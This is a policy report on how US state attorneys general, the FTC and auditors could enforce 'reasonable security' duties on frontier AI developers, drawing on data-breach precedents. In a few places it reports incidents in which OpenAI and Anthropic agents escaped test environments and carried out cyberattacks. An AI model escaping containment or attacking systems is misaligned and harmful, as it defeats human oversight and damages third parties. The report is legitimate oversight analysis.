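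States might also learn more by sharing what they receive with each other. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed sharing confidential frontier safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help an attorney general only if the agency that received the report agreed to share it.

### What subpoenas and lawsuits add

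The summer's incidents led several attorneys general to use their general powers, which do not depend on a frontier AI law. In August 2026 Iowa's attorney general led fifteen states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office accused the company of unleashing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

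California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

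The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Attorney General Bonta's office did obtain an important admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

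OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. That would give the state far more information than SB 53's reports do, but if the parties settle early, much of the evidence may never become public.

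The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of a framework. It also alleges that the company kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were "insufficient to contain" its models. This second claim concerns adequacy, and a court could not decide it just by comparing OpenAI's conduct with its documents.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, so the court may have to weigh the two.

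These laws probably appeal partly because of their remedies. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty, but under these laws Bonta also seeks court orders changing OpenAI's conduct and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The court could find many more violations if it counted each misleading statement, or each person misled, separately.

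The suit concerns AI agents that escaped from a test, and its reasoning would be harder to apply to stolen weights. When somebody steals a developer's model, the developer is also a victim, and the state would have to show that poor protection endangered the public. The claim about misleading statements would apply more easily, because a company that exaggerates its defences against thieves misleads people much as one that exaggerates its control over tests does. In early December the state's claims were still allegations, and OpenAI argued that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

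Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. With such an order, an attorney general could rely on an outside reviewer for much of the work of judging the company's security.

Private groups can also try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups did so, seeking court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty, but SB 53 doesn't stop others from suing under laws that let them.

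### The agreement with OpenAI

Bonta has separate authority over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI needed his approval to restructure in 2025, and he gave it after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The commitments included an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also reviewed the restructuring and allowed it on conditions of her own.

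If OpenAI neglected one of these commitments, Bonta could presumably enforce the agreement even if the lapse did not violate SB 53. He would not have to show a catastrophic risk. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so the company still makes the first judgment about whether a model is secure enough. The agreement does not cover other developers.

In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, mainly because they thought it failed to protect OpenAI's charitable mission and assets (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). His November suit relies on the unfair competition and nuisance laws, so it does not depend on reopening the agreement.

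### Staff and expertise

Bonta's complaint gives some idea of who California has assigned to OpenAI. Below his name it lists eight lawyers: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. Technical staff and hired experts would not normally appear there, so the list doesn't show whether anyone on the case has secured a large computer network. Eight lawyers could run a serious case about misleading statements, but they would need expert witnesses to argue that a foreign state could have stolen model weights. Few people have worked on securing a frontier model and since left the companies that make them.

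New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a specialist team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November 2026. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit would enforce state AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology.

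The New York attorney general's ASSET unit appeared to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), but it was still hiring lawyers in late November. It will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, synthetic performers, intimate images and data breaches. Chatbot cases involve identifiable victims and familiar consumer law, and they could easily take up most of a small team's time. The unit is also supposed to lend technical expertise to the rest of the office, so it will need technical staff as well as lawyers.

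DIGIT, the office that receives New York's reports, was also small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) named Marc Gilman as the office's first full-time hire. Finance.ua's Russian-language news report *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* said he was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company. It put the state's budget for carrying out the RAISE Act at $10.4 million, including staff and computer systems, and noted that the state had not said how large the office would become.

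The governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks and will independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems. According to The Paypers, the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If its researchers include people who know how to break into well-defended networks, and they can see the parts of a framework that developers redact, they could tell the state whether its measures would stop a capable thief.

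By early December the state had opened its registration portal, and large developers had until 1 January 2027 to register. The Department of Financial Services had also set quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries. Its power to make rules may prove more important. In January 2026, before the legislature settled the final text, the law firm Alston & Bird described the department as responsible for "setting standards" for frontier model safety, transparency and incident reporting. A rule requiring frameworks to specify which attackers the developer's security should stop would fit well with the amended act's demand for detail, but requiring every developer to reach SL4 would go well beyond that demand and be harder to defend.

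Attorneys general have also looked for expertise in the industry. The Attorney General Alliance, an association of these officials, set up an AI task force in November 2025 in partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The task force's stated aims include baseline safeguards, particularly for children. Consulting developers makes sense because they know the most about how they protect their models, but an office that learns from OpenAI what good security looks like may find it harder to argue in court that OpenAI's security is inadequate.

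Elections may also interrupt the work. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, and each can change their office's priorities. Some of them campaigned on AI safety, so the turnover could lead to more cases.

### Federal standards and federal pre-emption

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, the state treats it as complying with SB 53's section on incident reports for as long as it meets that standard. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the standard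 violates SB 53.

This route does not affect the duties about the framework, but it could reduce what California learns. The federal document need not require reports to the state, so an incident might be reported only to a federal agency. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that in September 2026 six AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House promising "robust internal controls". A voluntary statement of principles doesn't look like a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and internal controls are different from incident reporting.

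Federal pre-emption would go much further, because it could override the state acts altogether. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to do this through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that favoured a "minimally burdensome" federal regime, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. By October 2026 Bonta's office had counted three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, all of which he had opposed.

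An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and this one did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois enacted SB 315 later that year. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The contract exception could matter for companies that supply the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

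In September 2026 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. A federal statute could give them stronger standards to enforce or take away their power to enforce. If Congress displaced only the state laws written specifically for AI, attorneys general would lose the frameworks and incident reports those laws require but could still enforce consumer protection and nuisance laws. Bonta's case against OpenAI could then continue, and a court might still have to decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

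## How have enforcers and courts given meaning to "reasonable security" before?

American officials have spent two decades deciding whether companies protect personal data well enough, usually under laws as vague as those on frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, began bringing such cases in 2005 under an act that prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". State attorneys general brought others under state law. California, for example, requires businesses to protect personal information with "reasonable security procedures and practices" but doesn't list any.

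In most cases, hackers stole data, the company had to tell its customers, and officials investigated. The officials then accused the company of a series of failures, and it settled by promising to correct them. Lawyers for other companies read the complaints and settlements to find out what officials expected.

### The CIS Controls as a minimum

Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, tried to make the state's standard more specific in the *California Data Breach Report* (2016). Companies had reported 657 breaches to her office in four years, affecting more than 49 million records of Californians. Her office recommended the Center for Internet Security's Critical Security Controls, 20 groups of measures drawn up by security practitioners. The measures include keeping an inventory of every device on the network, restricting administrator accounts and hiring people to attack the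 company's own systems. Harris's office called the list a minimum and wrote that a company lacked reasonable security if it failed to implement all the controls relevant to it.

This let lawyers argue that a company's security was unreasonable without first having to establish what "reasonable" means. Companies could not use it to prove that their security was reasonable, because a company can meet a minimum and still fall short of what its situation requires. A court could also disregard the recommendation, since it was not a regulation. In 2018, Ohio's legislature instead used the same list to protect companies, giving those that reasonably conform to the CIS Controls or another recognised framework a defence in some lawsuits over breaches.

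Harris's office relied on an existing list of security measures from CIS, and an attorney general could rely on RAND's security levels for model weights in the same way. But the CIS list covers measures that nearly every organisation needs, whereas each RAND level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop, so an official who adopted the levels would still have to choose one.

### Two multistate settlements

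In late 2013, criminals used a contractor's stolen login to get into the retailer Target's network and took details of more than 41 million payment cards. Target settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia in 2017 for $18.5 million. It agreed to separate the systems that handle card data from the rest of its network, to use two-factor login for certain accounts and to put an executive in charge of a comprehensive security programme. It also had to hire an independent expert to assess its security.

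The attorneys general could write these terms without settling any difficult technical question. Separating card data from other systems was ordinary advice long before the breach, and the thieves' route through the network had shown why it mattered. It was harder to judge whether the new programme as a whole was good enough, and for that the settlement relied on the outside assessor, whom Target chose and paid.

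The settlement with Equifax, a credit reporting company, dealt with a larger breach. In March 2017 Equifax received a warning about a flaw in software it used. Its security team ordered staff to fix the flaw within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Intruders used the flaw to take data on about 147 million people. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

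The FTC's part of that settlement expanded the outside assessor's duties and limited its discretion. Every two years, an assessor must review Equifax's security, interview employees, take its own samples and identify the evidence for each conclusion. The FTC can approve or reject the assessor each time. Equifax's board must also certify every year that the company has complied.

In February 2020, federal prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the Equifax theft. The settlement therefore concerned the kind of attacker that makes model weights so hard to protect. But officials had not needed to decide whether a credit bureau should be able to withstand a foreign military, because Equifax had left a publicly known flaw open for months and much weaker attackers could have used it.

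### Wyndham and fair notice

Few companies fought these cases to the end, but the hotel group Wyndham took one question to a federal appeals court. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) describes how hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said they stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that hotels stored card data in readable text and that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both its user name and password.

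The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that the company's security was unfair and that its privacy policy was deceptive because the policy claimed encryption and firewalls that Wyndham did not use. Wyndham asked the trial court to dismiss the case and appealed when the judge refused. The appeal concerned only the unfairness claim, and at that stage the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true.

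Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. The constitution's guarantee of due process entitles people to fair notice of what is forbidden before the government punishes them, and Wyndham claimed a right to know the FTC's standards with "ascertainable certainty". The court rejected this in four steps:

1. Companies are entitled to that degree of certainty when a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a law, because an agency may choose an interpretation that nobody could have predicted.
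2. Wyndham had itself insisted, on seven occasions by the court's count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference.
3. The court would therefore interpret the statute itself, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant.
4. For a civil law regulating business, notice is sufficient if a company can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

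Under the statute's test, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The court explained that applying this test to security means weighing the probability and size of the harm at a given level of protection against the cost of stronger protection. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline but did not think Wyndham's was, because the FTC had accused the company of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one. They wrote that after the second break-in, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find against it.

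The court also considered what Wyndham could have read. A guidebook the FTC published in 2007 advised against many of the practices at issue. The FTC had also published complaints against other companies, and the judges matched the allegations against Wyndham one by one with those in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor. They thought such complaints helped companies see the risk. But they agreed with Wyndham that the settlements were "of little use" for understanding the law, since the companies admitted no liability and the terms concerned future conduct. They also recognised that it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have studied FTC complaints. When asked, the FTC's lawyer could give no example of the agency telling the public to do so.

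The judges left open whether Wyndham's security had actually been unreasonable. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided it.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD, a small company that tested samples for cancer, did fight to the end. Judge Tjoflat (2018) set out the facts for the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. In about 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager shared her documents folder, which for almost a year contained a file with personal details of 9,300 people. A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

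The FTC brought a complaint against LabMD in 2013, but the agency's own administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that substantial injury had occurred or was likely. In 2016 the commissioners overruled him. They held that exposing medical information was itself an injury, and that leaving the file where millions of strangers could download it was likely to cause more. They ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. An outside professional would have had to assess the programme every two years for twenty years and certify that it was effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection.

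The Eleventh Circuit set the order aside at LabMD's request. Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) points out that the court decided the case on an argument that took up only six pages of the two sides' briefs. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, then considered what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce its order.

Tjoflat imagined a contempt hearing in which the FTC accuses LabMD of breaking the order because its programme lacks some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, until the court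 was managing the company's security. LabMD could also have owed up to $41,484 for each day it violated the order, and the court thought penalties this large required precise commands.

The court thought that an order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable. A compliance auditor could have checked whether LabMD was following such an order. The FTC had instead ordered LabMD to have adequate security, which left the meaning of "adequate" open to argument each time. *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific*, by the law firm Dechert, emphasises that the judges did not review the finding that LabMD had broken the law. A legislature may therefore be able to use a word like "reasonable" in a statute even where a court could not enforce an order that merely repeats it.

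### Later orders, and what binds a state

The FTC rewrote its data security orders after losing in court. In a January 2020 blog post, Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described three changes made during 2019. The new orders list specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. They require senior management to take part in data security. They also set stricter rules for assessors, who must identify their evidence and may not withhold documents from the FTC by claiming certain legal privileges. The Equifax settlement was one of these orders.

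The newer orders still require a comprehensive programme in general terms, and add specific measures. An appeals court might therefore find part of an order too vague, but such challenges are unlikely to be frequent, because a company that agrees to an order usually gives up the right to challenge it.

Neither ruling binds California, New York or Illinois when the state enforces its own AI law. Both rulings interpret a federal statute, and each binds only the federal courts in its own region. *Wyndham* covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and *LabMD* covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But every state must provide due process, so a developer could raise the same arguments in any state court, and the judge might find either ruling persuasive.

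*Wyndham* would mostly help the state. An attorney general who sues under SB 53 normally asks the court to interpret the act itself, so the developer would probably be entitled only to the weaker form of notice. New York may be different because its Department of Financial Services can make rules. If a court deferred to the department's reading of its own rule, a developer could claim the right to "ascertainable certainty". Large penalties could also lead a court to expect clearer notice. The Third Circuit noted that civil laws with "quasi-criminal" penalties may receive stricter review, and a developer could have argued that SB 1047's fines, which were a percentage of training cost, were quasi-criminal.

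*LabMD* would matter most to an attorney general who wanted a court order. An order to keep model weights "reasonably secure" would invite the same battle of experts. An order to reach SL4 on RAND's scale would at least specify the kind of attacker to defend against, but experts could still disagree at the hearing about whether the developer had reached it. An order to keep weights in isolated storage and limit how fast data can leave it would be much easier to enforce, but it might become outdated within a year or two, and an intruder could find a route that it doesn't cover.

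### Whether settlements make law

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's settlements work much like the common law, which judges build up case by case. Hardly any of the cases produced a judgment, but lawyers studied the settlements like precedents, and the agency was fairly consistent from one to the next. They also argued that the FTC had moved over time from holding companies to their own privacy promises towards enforcing basic standards that apply whatever a company has promised. If enforcers did the same with frontier AI frameworks, a developer's duty to follow its own framework could gradually become a duty to meet basic security standards.

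Advice to companies supports their description. After the *Wyndham* ruling, Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) told clients to adapt their security to the consent decrees and guidelines that "outline the contours of reasonableness". The judges had said the consent decrees were of little use for learning what the statute required, although they thought the FTC's guidebook could have helped Wyndham. Companies may still be wise to read the decrees, because an official's view of the law affects whom the official sues, whether or not a court would agree.

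*The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Danielle Citron, 2016) makes a related argument about the states, based on interviews with attorneys general and their staff and on documents from their offices. Citron found that they had filled gaps in federal law through guidance, negotiation and joint cases, and had sometimes established protections before Congress or the FTC did. But she criticised them for relying too much on informal agreements that carry little legal weight, and for rarely publishing letters that explain why they had closed an investigation. Without those letters, a company can learn from settlements what officials thought was too weak, but not what they thought was good enough.

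Critics of the settlements reply that no court has tested them. Justin Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, objected that the common law depends on judges who hear both sides and give reasons, whereas in a settlement the agency writes the accusation and the company pays to end the matter. A company may settle even a weak case against it because a trial would cost more and attract worse publicity. *Wyndham* and *LabMD*, the two best-known appeals on data security under the FTC's unfairness power, strengthen this objection because the appeals court did not find the company's security unreasonable in either case.

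Critics also think hindsight favours the enforcer. *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), from the law firm Wiley, described the FTC as bringing "post-hoc enforcement actions" against the victims of cyberattacks. After a break-in, everyone can see which weakness the intruder used, and it is easy to conclude that a careful company would have fixed it. Other companies with the same weakness may never hear from an official. This is a good reason to distrust settlements as evidence of what careful companies do. The criticism is weaker for failures like Wyndham's, where the third break-in involved weaknesses already exposed by the first two.

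Solove and Hartzog seem right about how the settlements work in practice, and the critics seem right that the settlements have little authority. The settlements are most reliable on basic security practices, where the same failures recur across cases and few experts would defend those failures.

### From stolen card numbers to stolen weights

Companies lose personal data so often that officials could learn from hundreds of cases, and breach laws require companies to disclose many of these breaches. Victims also notice when their data is misused. Wyndham, for example, learned of its third break-in from a credit card company whose customers had complained. If an intelligence service copies a model's weights, the theft may go unnoticed because no customer sees a strange charge and the developer still has its copy. SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the theft results in death or injury, so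 an attorney general might wait years for the first case.

A lack of cases makes it harder to apply *Wyndham*'s weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose stronger security would cost a developer $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. That would be worth it if a theft did more than $10 billion of harm. An enforcer can use past fraud to estimate the risk and harm of card data theft, but for model weights both would be largely guesswork, and opposing experts in court would probably give estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred.

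Comparing a frontier developer with its peers is also harder, as it would have been under SB 1047, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Thousands of businesses store card numbers, so an official can show that most of them use firewalls.

The most important difference between past cases and frontier AI security is the attackers. Officials defined "reasonable" mainly through failures of basic security, and most of what they demanded corresponds roughly to SL2, RAND's level for stopping professionals who look for easy targets. These cases would help an attorney general show that a developer with default passwords was careless, but they would help much less against a developer that had implemented all the CIS Controls and still lost its model weights to a foreign state. Even in the Equifax case, where prosecutors blamed a foreign military, no official decided how well a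 company must resist one.

Fair notice might be less of an obstacle than this suggests. RAND has published an account of which attackers might want to steal model weights and what would stop them, much as the FTC published a guidebook before the Wyndham break-ins. RAND is not an enforcer, so its report is weaker notice than the FTC's guidebook. But a developer that named foreign intelligence services as likely thieves in its own risk assessment could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen questions about its defenses against them.

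The methods of enforcement seem easier to apply to frontier AI developers than the "reasonable security" standard. An attorney general could demand a list of specific measures, require an outside assessor to give evidence for each conclusion and keep the right to reject the assessor. Claims about false statements also carry over well, because a developer's published framework, like Wyndham's privacy policy, describes security in a way that an enforcer can compare with the facts.

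### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC may soon apply this experience to AI developers. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

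On 14 October the FTC sent each of the two companies a demand for documents more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that it asked about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. These requests would help the FTC bring either kind of claim it made against Wyndham, that a company's protections were unfairly weak or that it misled people about them.

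The unfairness claim would be harder to make about stolen weights. The FTC has to show actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, and the people a stolen model endangers may have no dealings with the developer. It also could not rely on the commissioners' theory in *LabMD* that exposure is itself an injury, because the thief takes the company's own property, not a customer's medical record. A deception claim would at least avoid the question of whether the security was good enough, provided the false statement mattered to customers.

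On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, noted that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. The complaint about disproportionate scrutiny could matter legally if the FTC ever sought a penalty, because due process also forbids standards so loose that they encourage seriously discriminatory enforcement. The Third Circuit's ruling in Wyndham does not resolve this argument because the court found that the company had not properly raised it.

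The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC may therefore examine an outside reviewer's work as well as the developers' own. In early November, Infobae reported that the agency had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony. If the FTC settles with either company, the terms could become the first official list of safeguards for a frontier developer, although they would probably focus more on preventing agents from escaping than on preventing theft by intruders.

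## Which outside audits do Illinois and California now provide for?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California doesn't require this, but two laws it enacted in September 2026 set rules for auditors that companies choose to hire. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its frontier AI framework and the rules around it. The auditor has to judge how strong the security is only when checking the developer's own promises or public claims requires it.

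### How audits fell out of the 2025 bills

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, legislators in New York and California tried to revive the requirement. New York's RAISE bill, introduced in March 2025, would have required developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance and to send yearly reports to the attorney general. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the audit requirement raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and legislators removed it before passing the bill in June. The same week, the working group that Newsom had convened after his veto recommended third-party audits for California.

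In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection followed the recommendation and added yearly audits to SB 53. Auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol, a narrower task than checking compliance with a whole section of the law, as SB 1047 had proposed. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee's staff cited RAISE as a bill that required audits, although New York's legislators had dropped that requirement a month earlier.

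The audits stayed in SB 53 for less than two months. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that, without the audits, OpenAI's complaints about regulation stifling innovation looked even weaker.

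New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then proposed replacing RAISE's text with language nearly identical to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (December 2025). SB 53 no longer had an audit clause by then.

### Who must be audited in Illinois, and against what

In 2026 Illinois adopted the same Californian template and added an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has "no analog" in the other two states' laws. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in SB 53. Each must hire an auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until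 well after 1 January 2028.

The auditor must assess compliance with Section 10 of the act. This section contains:

- the duty to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, including its part on protecting model weights;
- the duty to publish a report on each new model, with summaries of the developer's risk assessments;
- the duty to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company;
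- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the framework;
- the limits on what a developer may redact from its published documents.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering all of the developer's obligations under the act, but the act's text requires a narrower audit. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in sections the audit doesn't cover. An auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported every incident to the state. However, the developer's framework has to cover how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor would check that the developer did what the framework describes.

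### The auditor's qualifications and access

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses its own auditor. The act doesn't create a licence for auditors or give any state body the power to approve them. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act doesn't mention expertise in cybersecurity, so a firm that has spent years testing whether AI models will help with dangerous requests could meet the requirement with no experience of defending networks against foreign intelligence services.

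The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover how to plan an audit and how much evidence to collect. They could help an Illinois auditor decide how many access records to sample, but they don't specify how hard it should be to steal a model.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

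The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may also impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring documents to be read on its premises, restricting note-taking and forbidding copies. Those rules make sense because an auditor's notes on a developer's defences would also be worth stealing. But they could make it difficult for the auditor to consult a specialist who is off site, or to compare this year's evidence with last year's.

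"Materials" most naturally means documents and records. Login records and the settings of security software would probably count, so an auditor could check more than written policies. The act doesn't give the auditor a right to test the defences by attacking the developer's systems, so the auditor would need the developer's consent to do that or would have to rely on tests the developer had already commissioned.

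### What the report contains, and who reads it

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there are "material deviations", the auditor must describe and explain them and recommend ways to improve the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the requirements. The lead auditor signs the report, which must name the people who took part, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

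The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor some discretion. In the earlier example, the developer promised to let only forty employees access its weights, but had forty-three names on the list and missed one review. The auditor may decide that these lapses are immaterial and leave them out. The attorney general could still sue over them, because the act penalises any failure to comply with the framework, however minor. A court would probably set a low penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

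Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

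The act gives neither the agency nor the attorney general a right to the unredacted report. The developer must show them the report on request, but again with redactions, so this adds little to the copy they have already received. The act also exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit. SB 1047 would have entitled California's Attorney General to the full audit report on request.

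This matters especially for the security of model weights, because a developer can justify redacting details of a weakness that would help thieves. The state might then learn that the auditor found a material deviation in how the developer protects its weights, but not what the deviation was.

A developer that skips the audit owes up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A critical report carries no penalty of its own, and the developer doesn't have to follow its recommendations or delay a model. But if the auditor finds that the developer broke its own framework, that can still lead to a penalty, because breaking the framework violates the act whether or not an auditor notices. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

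### Whether the auditor may call the security inadequate

The act allows an auditor to say that a developer's security is inadequate, but doesn't generally require the auditor to consider whether it is. As under SB 53, a developer complies on this point if it honestly describes weak protections and maintains all of them, and the auditor must report that it has complied.

The auditor must make a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. That term could cover anything from a sign-off procedure to a firewall, but the audit clause's only example is the appointment and empowerment of senior staff, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of management. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model, but an auditor can verify that the review took place and followed the described procedure without agreeing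 with its conclusion.

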